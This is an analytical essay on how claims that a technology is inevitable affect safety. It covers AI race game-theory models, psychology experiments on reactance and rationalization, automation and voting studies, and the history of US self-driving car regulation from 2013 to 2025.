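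A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety level, s, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.01 × s. It also loses 0.005, because the chance of disaster rises by 0.01 in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal at s = 0.5, so both teams settle there, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With n teams, the equilibrium is s = μ/(en), up to a maximum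 of 1.

A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1). For two hostile teams this is half their capability, so a team at 0.8 chooses 0.4 and a team at 0.2 chooses 0.1. The weak team's low safety level seldom harms it, because it wins only if the other team is weaker still.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8 and its rival's is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, it would score 0.4, and the rival could win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.1. A hostile rival would do so because it prefers a small chance of success to none. At a safety level of 0.3, the leader scores 0.5, which the rival cannot beat even with no precautions. The leader therefore chooses 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety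 level is its lead divided by e, again up to 1.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

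Less enmity always reduces the danger, because a team that minds a rival's success less gains less by taking risks to prevent it. Adding teams usually increases the danger. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, each of five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so lowering safety hurts it less but improves its chances just as much. When capabilities are public, a larger field also tends to have a smaller gap between the top two teams. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. A higher μ makes the race safer because skipping precautions improves a team's chances less.

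Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is safest. A team that doesn't know where it stands cannot tell when taking a risk would help it. Once it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a reason to cut precautions. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on enmity and on how much capability matters, as the second and fourth rows show.

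This model assumes that the technology will arrive, because some team always wins. It shows how people who accept arrival can still end up with little protection, even when complete safety is technically possible. Enmity and fear of a close rival reduce safety. A pledge to share the winner's profits would make losing less damaging, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that when nobody is clearly ahead, an early pledge can in theory restore full safety.

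### Luck, learning and the option to stop

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck in research. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the weaker side sometimes wins. When luck matters a lot, cutting precautions adds little to a team's chances, so teams are more careful. Public knowledge also becomes safer than private knowledge, because countries that learn they are far apart compete less. In the case the paper plots, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a team with a lead equal to a tenth of the full safety range wins more than about 65 percent of the time.

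Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as one of their historical examples. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the Soviets had 4 and the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that public knowledge of the gap might have prevented the rapid American buildup. But the United States kept building after it learned that it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The episode is stronger evidence that a mistaken belief can speed up a race than that correcting the belief will slow it down.

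Teams may also be able to wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models countries that choose in each period between using a technology and waiting until they understand it better. Safety improvements can then lose part of their benefit, because a country that would have waited may decide that the technology is now safe enough to use. Because of this effect, known as risk compensation, raising r in the earlier arithmetic may save less than rH. Raising r can even increase total risk if people respond by deploying something much more dangerous.

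In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Beyond a certain number of competitors, the firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to do them more harm than good. In an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. This is the rival argument with q close to 1. Dziuda and colleagues also find that a firm can improve matters by credibly committing to caution, because its competitors then have less reason to hurry.

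In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms developing a technology, each of which can stop for good. Going further increases a firm's profits but risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they stop at or before a definite point. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on which one the firms expect.

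The model describes a self-fulfilling expectation. A firm that hears and believes that its rival will build the technology whatever happens has less reason to stop. Its refusal to stop then gives the rival the same reason to continue. Nobody has measured how much real companies trust one another in this sense, so the model shows only that the mechanism is coherent. Monitoring has mixed effects in the model. Slow detection makes endless racing easier to sustain, but somewhat faster detection can at first tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

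In their next paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause and resume while safety research catches up. If the danger is low, firms race. If it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research. If it is high, only keeping pace is stable. Faster progress in safety makes cooperation easier, the opposite of risk compensation. The difference arises partly because a firm loses less by waiting when safety research soon catches up.

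Fudenberg and Koh also find that cooperation is harder when firms can hide their progress, since a firm can then build a large lead before its rival responds. This is compatible with what Armstrong and colleagues found about information, because the teams in that model choose precautions only once, after learning how strong a rival is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see whether a rival has kept its side of a bargain and respond if it hasn't.

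### When rules help

Rules can make a race safer, but they can also be unnecessary or harmful. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which careless teams work faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more. If the prize is close and large, the results depend on the chance of disaster, p, and the speed of a careless team relative to a careful one, v.

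Suppose careless teams work v = 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. Two careless teams reach the prize sooner, so each earns 1.5 times as much per round as two careful teams would, but loses it with probability p. If p is below 1 − 1/v, or 33 percent, the teams still earn more by being careless, and a rule against it would reduce their earnings. If p is above 1 − 1/(3v), or 78 percent, the danger is great enough that teams are careful without a rule. In between, all would do better if all were careful, but careless teams take over because a careless team competing against a careful one wins the whole prize. Han and colleagues think rules are needed only in this middle range, which grows as more teams join.

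The model's measure of welfare is the average payoff of the teams in the race, which leaves out people who might be hurt by a disaster but have no share in the prize. Counting them would shrink the range in which carelessness looks beneficial, so a regulator responsible for pedestrians could not rely on the 33 percent threshold.

When the prize is far off, teams care more about the income from each round than about finishing first, so careful teams do well and the chance of being caught matters more than speed. In some of these cases, teams are more cautious than is good for them. A claim that powerful AI will arrive soon may therefore weaken precautions more than a claim that it will arrive eventually. Han and colleagues note that rhetoric about how close the goal is could strongly influence a race, but leave this for future work.

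Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) make the point about belief more directly in a later paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, writing that belief in an AI race, "whether real or not", may lead people to cut corners. They assume this rather than test it. They then calculate the effects of possible responses and find that punishing careless teams can slow useful work when the danger is low. Helping careful teams move faster avoids this problem in several scenarios.

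As Collingridge warned, regulators often don't know how dangerous a technology is until late. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, tried to get around this problem by letting teams choose whether to sign a binding safety pledge and punishing only those who signed and broke it. Careful teams could then insist on working under a pledge, which exposed the careless ones. This approach gave good results at every level of danger in a short race. It requires someone to detect violations and impose a real penalty, so an ordinary corporate promise wouldn't qualify.

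Mandatory minimums can work in a similar way, because each company knows the others must meet them too. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that a minimum set too low can leave safety worse than having no rule would, and that rules help most when they cover every company involved in developing a product.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most of these models focus on races in which the winner takes everything. That assumption strengthens the argument that slowing down would let a rival win. It fits driverless taxis poorly, since a company that is second in Phoenix can still be first in another city. Where several companies can make a living, a delay of a few months does less damage to a company, so it can take precautions more easily.

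### Predictions for the evidence

If claims that a technology is inevitable persuade people only that it will arrive, decision-makers should shift from restraining it to protecting people from its harms. Legislators would give up bans and lengthy approval procedures but keep or add crash reporting, equipment standards and money for investigators. Total spending on safety could rise.

Restraint and protection should both fall if people also come to believe that they can't control the technology's form, or that precautions would make them lose a close race. Companies are more likely to respond this way than regulators, because a company that delays does so alone, while a regulator's rule also binds the company's domestic competitors. Both should fall most when a company thinks the prize is near and a rival is close. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*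 (2026) reports laboratory results consistent with this.

If support for delay and support for safety work both stayed the same, that would suggest that decision-makers did not believe the claim of inevitability, or had already made up their minds for other reasons. A fall in both would be harder to interpret, because lobbying could cause it even if nobody believed the claim. The most informative case would be a legislature that abandoned a ban because it thought the technology was coming, then passed protective rules that the companies opposed.

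## How people respond when told a change is certain

A person who becomes convinced that a technology is coming may change their mind about how bad it will be. Psychologists have studied two opposite responses to a restriction or change. People may come to view it more favorably because it seems certain, which is called rationalization, or oppose it more strongly because it still seems avoidable, which is called reactance.

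Either response could change the result of the calculation for restraint and protection, which treats the expected harm as fixed. Someone who has rationalized the technology might estimate the harm at 30 rather than 100. Protection that prevents 30 percent of that harm would then save only 9, less than the 10 it cost in the earlier example. Rationalization could therefore weaken support for safety work as well as for delay. Reactance should strengthen support for delay, at least among people who think they can still achieve it.

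### Certain and nearly certain restrictions

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that people's response to a restriction depends on how certain it is. In their first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts say lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing else. A second group also read that their government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. All the students then rated how much they would support lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

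Students who thought the lower limits were certain viewed them more favorably than the control group did. Those who thought the limits were only likely viewed them less favorably, although this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only students who drove often showed either effect, and among them the two effects were about equal in size.

The second experiment, with 258 US residents, concerned a ban on using a cell phone while driving. Some participants read that the ban was certain. Others read that there was either a quite small or a reasonable chance that officials would vote it down. A control group read about the dangers of phone use but not about a ban. Half the people in each group read about the United States and half about India. Everyone then rated how important using a phone while driving was to them, and how much it would bother them if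 they couldn't.

Americans who read that their own country would certainly ban using a phone while driving cared less about being able to do it than those who read the same news about India. Americans who read that the ban in their country might fail cared more, and it made little difference whether the chance of failure was small or reasonable. The comparison with India helps rule out the simpler explanation that people assume a law must be good if nobody opposes it. They could have assumed this about an Indian law too, but news about India had no clear effect on their attitudes.

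Both experiments were small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second. The statistical evidence from the second may also be weaker than reported. Laurin and colleagues list three degrees of freedom for comparisons between two groups, which normally have one. If these are ordinary F tests, the differences between the American and Indian versions remain significant with one degree of freedom, but the differences from the control group no longer meet the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value (the chance of a difference at least that large if the message had no effect) rises from 0.02 to about 0.06 for the certain ban and from 0.04 to about 0.10 for the very likely ban.

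No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of either experiment. In the nearest test, *Turning Restriction Into Change* (2019) compared a voluntary environmental initiative with two mandatory versions. Neither mandatory version provoked significantly more reactance than the voluntary one, but the experiment had only about 110 participants and could easily have missed a real effect.

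Some studies behind related theories have also failed to replicate. Research on rationalization draws partly on cognitive dissonance theory, the idea that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. The largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat one of that theory's classic experiments failed, as discussed in *When replication fails what to conclude and not to conclude* (Sleegers et al., 2024). A 2026 attempt in Japan to repeat a 2005 study by Kay and others on how people defend the social order also failed, according to FORRT's database entry *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*. Neither replication concerned the effect of certainty, but both failures are reasons not to rely heavily on two small experiments.

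### Why near certainty may provoke opposition

Ten years earlier, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, had found a smoother pattern. Just before the 2000 US presidential election, they surveyed 288 people, varying how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore seemed to win. Democrats and Republicans both rated a candidate as more desirable when his chances seemed better, even if they opposed him. In a second study, 203 students considered a tuition increase or cut that was more or less likely to happen. When the change was large enough to matter to them, they rated it as more desirable the more likely it seemed, even if it was an increase.

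These results conflict with the 2012 experiments on how people respond to a change that is very likely but not certain, the case that matters most for inevitability claims. In the earlier studies, people became more accepting of an unwelcome outcome as it grew more likely. In the later ones, people opposed a ban more when they heard it was very likely than when they heard nothing about it, and they became more accepting only when it was certain. The results may differ because people stood to lose different things. A driver who hears of a phone ban stands to lose a specific freedom and may hope to keep it, while a voter whose candidate is behind stands to lose a contest that was always open. This explanation came after the results, and neither set of studies tested it.

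The same forecast about driverless vehicles could have opposite effects on different people. A commuter who sees driverless taxis as one more way to get to work may accept them more readily as their arrival seems more likely. A taxi driver who sees them as a threat to a livelihood may fight harder, as long as a vote is still to come or a permit could still be refused.

People who are told that a technology is inevitable may still see it as uncertain. Laurin and colleagues point out that people may perceive even a definite restriction as uncertain, and that this perception may matter more than the facts. Someone who hears that driverless trucks are inevitable, and then sees a state legislature debating whether to ban them, has good reason to think the outcome is still undecided. Missed deadlines should have a similar effect. A company that wants people to accept its product might then do worse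 by announcing that it is almost certain to arrive than by saying nothing.

People who cannot stop a change may also direct their anger at something they can still control. *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) examined compulsory Covid-19 vaccination in surveys and experiments with 4,629 people in Germany and the United States. It found that reactance to a mandate could reduce people's intention to get a flu vaccine and to follow other protective measures. Similarly, people angry about a technology they cannot stop may refuse to cooperate with the rules meant to make it safer.

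### Before and after a change takes effect

Resistance often falls once a change is in force. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) reports seven studies of this effect. One used almost 50,000 responses to European surveys from 2005 and 2006, when several countries were banning smoking in workplaces. Opposition was stronger in countries that planned a ban for the coming year, and it dropped considerably in places such as Belgium and Scotland after their bans began (Reynolds, 2025, *Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed*). The other survey data covered seat belt laws in the United States and lower speed limits in the Netherlands.

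A fall in opposition after a smoking ban could mean that people tried the new rule and found it tolerable. To remove experience from the comparison, the researchers also used imaginary policies. In one experiment, 719 people imagined a 30 percent tax increase on cars, alcohol or meat. Those who imagined a future increase felt angrier at the government than those who imagined one already in place. In another, 600 people considered a ban on commuting by car. Those who thought the ban was still ahead felt they had more to lose personally, while those who thought it was in force paid more attention to its benefits for society. Imagined experience may still have played a part, because some participants read that the rule had lasted a year and could have assumed that it had not gone badly.

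In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) looked for the same shift within days of a real change, before people had much time to learn from it. When San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles, residents surveyed on the Tuesday after the ban began viewed it more favorably than those surveyed on the Tuesday before. Americans rated Donald Trump's presidency more favorably in the three days after his 2017 inauguration than they had beforehand. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, this was true even of people who had wanted another candidate or thought Trump had performed badly at the inauguration.

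How much people rationalize a change varies with the person and the issue, Laurin said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing*. According to the article, American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, but the Supreme Court's decision to legalize same-sex marriage moved opinion less.

The German and Austrian results and the finding that people accept a certain restriction before it begins can both be true, because the studies made different comparisons. Granulo and colleagues compared future rules with existing ones, while Laurin and colleagues compared certain rules with uncertain ones and with no rule. People could be somewhat more accepting of a rule once they know it is coming and much more accepting once it takes effect. For technology, this would mean that driverless taxis on the street would change more minds than any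 forecast about them. It would also give companies an advantage if they deploy first and argue about the rules later, when opposition has weakened and, as Collingridge warned, control has become expensive.

The pattern could also help regulators, since all of these studies concern rules or elected leaders, not machines. A braking standard that annoys car owners before it takes effect may annoy them much less a year later. Explaining a rule's purpose also helps. In an experiment with 622 people, those who read that a car-commuting ban was meant to improve health and public safety and cut emissions were less angry about it before it began. Granulo, quoted in the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025), concludes that "resistance is less robust than many politicians fear."

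### Automation and the belief that nobody could have prevented it

Americans tend to see job losses from automation as harder to prevent than those from trade. In *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) asked 835 US residents in early 2021 to read a newspaper-style article about layoffs at a factory. The article blamed either labor-saving technology, foreign competition (especially from China) or restructuring by new management. Participants then said whether anyone could have prevented the layoffs, what the government should do and what the workers should do next.

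| Answer | Automation | Trade | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layoffs were inevitable | 49.5% | 30.3% | 36.8% |
| The federal government could have prevented them | 6% | 21% | 3% |
| The government should do nothing | 9% | 5% | 11% |
| Workers should retrain for a new occupation before looking for a job | 28% | 20% | 17% |

Half of the people who read about automation called the layoffs inevitable, but only 9 percent wanted the government to do nothing. The others chose financial help for workers, import tariffs, or higher taxes and stricter rules on labor-saving technology. People who read about restructuring were less likely to call the layoffs inevitable but no more likely to support government action. These answers suggest that people can think a loss was unavoidable and still want protection from its effects. When the cause was automation, people were also more likely to recommend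 retraining, which helps workers adapt to the change but doesn't stop it.

The experiment varied the cause of the layoffs and measured belief in inevitability afterward, so it cannot show how that belief affects policy preferences. Calling the layoffs inevitable was also the only way for respondents to say that nobody could have prevented them, and that answer referred to the job losses rather than the technology. A person could choose it and still think the government should have controlled how quickly the factory installed its machines.

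Chugunova and colleagues paired the survey with data on American elections from 2000 to 2016. They estimated how exposed each local labor market was to industrial robots and to Chinese imports. They predicted the spread of robots in America from their earlier spread in five European countries, to reduce the influence of local conditions such as weakening unions. A typical difference in exposure to robots lowered average household income per adult by $571, and a comparable difference in exposure to Chinese imports lowered it by $762. An increase of about half a robot per thousand workers reduced growth in the presidential vote by 1 percentage point over eight years, but imports had no detectable effect on the vote. They estimate that robots reduced turnout by about a million voters in each eight-year period.

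Chugunova and colleagues explain the difference in turnout by arguing that people vote partly because they expect a government to do something for them. If workers think no government can protect them from automation, they have less reason to vote than workers who blame imports and can support a candidate who promises tariffs. In their abstract, the researchers present this difference in beliefs as the cause, but their evidence shows only that it is a possible cause. Nobody asked the voters in those counties what they thought was inevitable, and the researchers did not observe whether survey participants voted. Participants strongly agreed that voting was important whichever article they had read.

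Political campaigns offer another explanation. During presidential elections, campaigns ran fewer and cheaper television ads in the areas most exposed to robots. These ads were more likely to mention jobs together with trade and less likely to mention Social Security. Workers may not have voted because neither party talked about their problem, or the parties may have spent less because they didn't expect those workers to vote. Either way, people hurt by automation could lose influence over policy without deciding that automation was inevitable.

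### Messages about automation and demands for policy

Making people more aware that automation is coming does not seem enough to make them want more government help. Baobao Zhang ran three experiments and found that raising awareness did not increase support for policies to prepare workers, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Jeffrey (2021), in *Automation and the future of work*, surveyed 2,500 UK residents and found that support for redistribution stayed the same or fell as people felt more vulnerable to automation. Support rose when participants also read arguments that led them to see the resulting inequality as unfair.

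These results cast some doubt on the idea that people who expect a technology will turn from blocking it to preparing for it. They may also need a reason to think the outcome will be bad, unfair or possible to improve. The tone of a message seems to matter too. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's effects on the environment lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidies.

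*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the fall of 2024. Some participants read an invented politician's statement about automation and AI. An optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and a pessimistic one predicted worse conditions and fewer jobs. A balanced version described the future as uncertain and mentioned possible gains and losses. In the group that read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic version lowered demand for intervention by 2.6 percentage points, while the balanced version raised it by 4.0 points and the pessimistic version by 6.7 points.

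People who demanded intervention did not necessarily act on it. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced people's willingness to sign an online petition by 3 to 3.5 points, and the pessimistic statement did not increase it. About 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on the policies people wanted. The US election and the fall of the German government in the meantime may have contributed, but the original effects were also modest.

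The balanced statement presented the future as open, so it is the closest this experiment comes to the opposite of an inevitability claim. It also described the effects on jobs differently from the other versions and promised different policies, so the 4-point increase cannot be attributed to uncertainty alone. Every version, including the optimistic one, promised that the politician would act, whereas an inevitability claim usually implies that politicians can do little.

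When companies call a technology inevitable, they usually describe it as beneficial too. If the audience then becomes less interested in regulation, the description of benefits may be the only cause. Opinion polls on the pace of AI cannot separate the effects of the two claims, because pollsters do not control what people heard beforehand.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have told a random group of people that AI is inevitable and then measured their support for regulation. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes experiments that came close. They measured support for AI rules, including audits of data and a new federal regulator, among 7,867 US adults. Many of the messages concerned fairness, rights and responsibility. Some described AI as already part of daily life, which is a claim about the present rather than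 about what must happen next.

The closest research tests arguments about the threat from a rival's AI. Pierce Veitch, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett, psychologists at the University of Kent, summarize four studies from the United States, Britain and Australia in the program for EASP's conference *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026). In a survey of 913 people, those who felt more threatened by another group's AI were more likely to favor deregulation, but this is only a correlation. The researchers then showed 762 people appeals about the threat from a rival's AI development. The appeals made them feel more threatened but did not increase their stated support for deregulation.

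In a further study with 595 people, similar appeals made participants more willing to consent when a government revoked AI rules, by changing what the researchers call soft attitudes, such as tolerance, acceptance and opinions of the leader. A government that wants to repeal a safety rule may not need enthusiastic support, so surveys that measure only support for deregulation could miss most of the influence of talk about a race. The summary doesn't give the size of the effect. The appeals also worked through fear of a rival, which is different from a belief that nobody can stop the technology.

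A direct test would give everyone the same account of AI's benefits and dangers and vary only whether its arrival was described as certain, very likely or undecided. Researchers would ask about delaying AI separately from making it safer, to distinguish rationalizing its arrival from simply believing it will arrive. They would also need a group that read nothing about the future, to show whether describing arrival as very likely provokes opposition. Participants would have to answer again some weeks later, since the effects in Battiston and colleagues' experiment did not last.

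### From the public to regulators

Almost everyone in these experiments was a student or a member of the public, judging a change that other people would decide on. But when a company tells a transport official that driverless trucks are inevitable, that official may be the person who decides whether to license them. The claim is then partly a prediction about the official's own behavior, which the official has good reason to doubt. The official might also see it as a challenge to the agency's authority and become stricter. This would be a form of reactance, but nobody appears to have tested whether regulators react this way.

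Rationalization may also be weaker among officials. In the experiments it appeared mainly in people with something personal at stake, such as frequent drivers and committed party supporters. Regulators won't lose their jobs to driverless trucks, so they have less need to feel better about them. They could gain a personal stake later, because once an agency has approved a technology, its staff have reputations to protect and may underestimate the harms.

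Unlike survey participants, officials also often have technical staff, legal duties and time to check a forecast. These should make them less likely to be swayed by a slogan, but not every official has them. In surveys in 2022 and 2023, many local policymakers in the United States said they felt underprepared and poorly informed when making decisions about AI. Such officials are more likely to depend on other people's forecasts, and the companies developing the technology usually have the most detailed ones.

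Inevitability claims can influence regulators and legislators through the public, even if these officials ignore the claims. Granulo and colleagues note that policymakers often avoid far-reaching measures because they expect opposition. An official may therefore abandon a safety rule because it angers people beforehand, even if they would soon have accepted it. The turnout figures suggest a slower effect. If workers threatened by automation stop voting, a legislator has less reason to pay for their protection, whether or not the legislator thinks automation could have been stopped.

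## How US regulators wrote rules for self-driving cars

Since 2013, US regulators have published statements about what they expected to happen with self-driving cars and what they wanted companies to do. Most came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the Department of Transportation that regulates vehicle safety. The reasons officials gave in these documents may not have been their real ones.

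Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA doesn't approve cars before they go on sale, but it can test them afterward and order recalls. States license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic laws. No federal standard covered automated driving in 2013, so a company could legally sell a self-driving car as long as the car had the steering wheel, pedals and mirrors that existing standards required.

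### From testing only to "inevitable"

In May 2013, NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* predicted that cars might change more in the next 10 to 20 years than in the previous hundred. But the agency thought it "too soon" to judge whether anyone could build a car that drove itself safely everywhere. It advised states to allow self-driving cars on public roads only for testing, with a licensed driver in the driver's seat. It also suggested that states require companies to log incident-free miles before testing on public roads, submit a plan for protecting other road users and report crashes and near crashes.

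The same uncertainty led NHTSA to put off setting technical standards, which it feared would hold back safer technology. It hoped to finish the first phase of research toward basic safety requirements within four years, but had no separate funding for the work. That November its administrator, David Strickland, told a House subcommittee that the future of the automobile was "extremely bright" (*How Autonomous Vehicles Will Shape the Future of Surface Transportation*, 2013).

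By January 2016 the agency had changed its forecast, writing in an update that automated vehicles were "nearing the point at which widespread deployment is feasible" (NHTSA, 2016). It promised to remove obstacles, use exemptions from existing standards and speed up adoption where appropriate. This was partly a response to new information, since Google's test cars had driven more than a million miles by then, but the agency still had no way to measure whether such a car was safe.

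Eight months later, Anthony Foxx, the secretary of transportation, introduced the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) with three "realities" that made guidance necessary. The first was that "the rise of new technology is inevitable", the second that early guidance would improve safety more, and the third that today's unknowns would become known. Foxx used inevitability as a reason for the government to act early, as someone would who had given up on restraining the technology but still believed in protecting people.

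The protection was voluntary, however. The U.S. Department of Transportation asked each company to send NHTSA a signed letter covering 15 areas, from cybersecurity to ethics, at least four months before it began testing a new automated feature on public roads. For each area, the company would say that it met the guidance, that it didn't, or that the area did not apply. The department said it might make these letters compulsory later. It chose guidance over binding rules because guidance was quicker to issue.

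The department also raised the idea of approving self-driving cars before sale, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with autopilots on airliners, but did not endorse it. Approval would have required a new law and a much larger staff, and at first NHTSA would have had to rely on engineering judgment because no objective test of an automated driver existed. The aviation regulator noted that it deals with only a few manufacturers, who rarely introduce an entirely new airliner. These difficulties would have existed even if nobody had called the technology inevitable.

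### Voluntary guidance under a new administration

Within a year, the Trump administration replaced the policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which the U.S. Department of Transportation published in September 2017. In it, the new secretary, Elaine Chao, wrote that the country was "on the verge" of one of the most important innovations in transportation history. The department called its approach nonregulatory and described the guidance as "entirely voluntary, with no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism". It no longer asked companies for a report four months before testing, and told them they did not have to delay testing or deployment to prepare one.

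The department cut the 15 areas to 12 by dropping privacy, ethics, and registration and certification. It also changed its suggested answers, so that a company could state that it had considered an area during development or that the area did not apply. On the earlier form, companies could answer that they did not meet the guidance. On the new form, they no longer had to say whether they met it, so a company could complete the form truthfully after considering a precaution and rejecting it.

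The U.S. Department of Transportation strongly encouraged states not to turn the guidance into law either, because conflicting state rules could slow deployment. The same month, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would eventually have let each manufacturer put up to 100,000 vehicles a year on the road without meeting every existing standard. The bill, which would also have required safety assessments, stalled in the Senate.

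The next revision came in October 2018, seven months after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Preparing for the Future of Transportation* kept the voluntary approach and argued that postponing tests until every risk was gone would mean "delaying the realization of global reductions in risk". The department planned to rewrite standards that assumed a human driver, and its press release explained that the word "driver" could now include an automated system (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2018).

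Officials in 2018 were less certain than Foxx that the technology would take over. In *AV 3.0 Roll Out*, Chao (2018) said that fully self-driving cars "don't exist yet" and that nearly three-quarters of American drivers were afraid to ride in one. At a summit that year, she promised the U.S. Department of Transportation would not assume everyone would adopt self-driving cars. Her department defended light rules mainly by arguing that regulation would stifle innovation, which does not depend on the technology being inevitable.

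Chao also argued that voluntary reporting had made commercial aviation safer, because people share more information when they don't fear punishment. That is a good argument for adding voluntary reports to a system of compulsory approval, which airlines and aircraft makers already had but self-driving car companies did not. The Center for Auto Safety (2018), a consumer group, objected to what it called the U.S. Department of Transportation's "hands-off approach to basic safety regulation". A fourth version of the guidance in 2020 kept the same approach, and the department again promised not to "pick winners or losers".

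### Compulsory crash reports

NHTSA first made companies report crashes in June 2021, five months after President Biden took office. *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars or the more advanced kinds of driver assistance. They had one day to report a serious crash, such as one that killed someone, sent someone to a hospital or set off an airbag, and had to report other self-driving crashes monthly. A company that failed to comply risked a fine of up to $22,992 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $115 million.

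NHTSA based its reasons on current risks. It said that self-driving systems created "new and unique risks" and that driver assistance was already common on public roads, where drivers might rely on it too much. It also wrote that vehicle safety law is preventive and that finding defects should not have to wait for injuries or deaths. As in earlier documents, the agency mentioned the technology's rapid evolution, but this time as a reason for closer oversight. In 2013 it had cited this as a reason not to regulate.

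The order covered 108 companies. It ended the hands-off period only for reporting, because it set no standard for how well an automated system had to drive. Jones Day's *Hands Off No More* (2021), a law firm's note to clients, treated it as the end of the hands-off period as a whole. The order showed that NHTSA could act quickly under its existing powers. The agency sent its *Request for Emergency Processing of Information Collection Request* (2021) to the White House budget office, which must clear new paperwork requirements, only a day before issuing the order. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) continued the reporting requirement, which officials had originally limited to three years.

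### The 2025 framework and the 2026 proposals

In its last days, the Biden administration proposed a voluntary program that would have offered companies easier exemptions in return for more data and independent assessment. The second Trump administration announced its own framework in April 2025. Its three principles were to prioritize the safety of vehicles already operating, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and enable commercial deployment. Sean Duffy, the secretary of transportation, said the country was "in a race with China to out-innovate".

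This is the rival argument, and US companies did have a rival in China. The Chinese company Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week that October, about as many as Waymo had reported in the spring. But a robotaxi in Wuhan doesn't compete for passengers with one in Phoenix, and the US government had already adopted a rule barring Chinese automated-driving software from new cars, starting with the 2027 model year. American companies could lose sales in other countries or fall behind in technology, but Chinese robotaxis were unlikely to take their business in the US.

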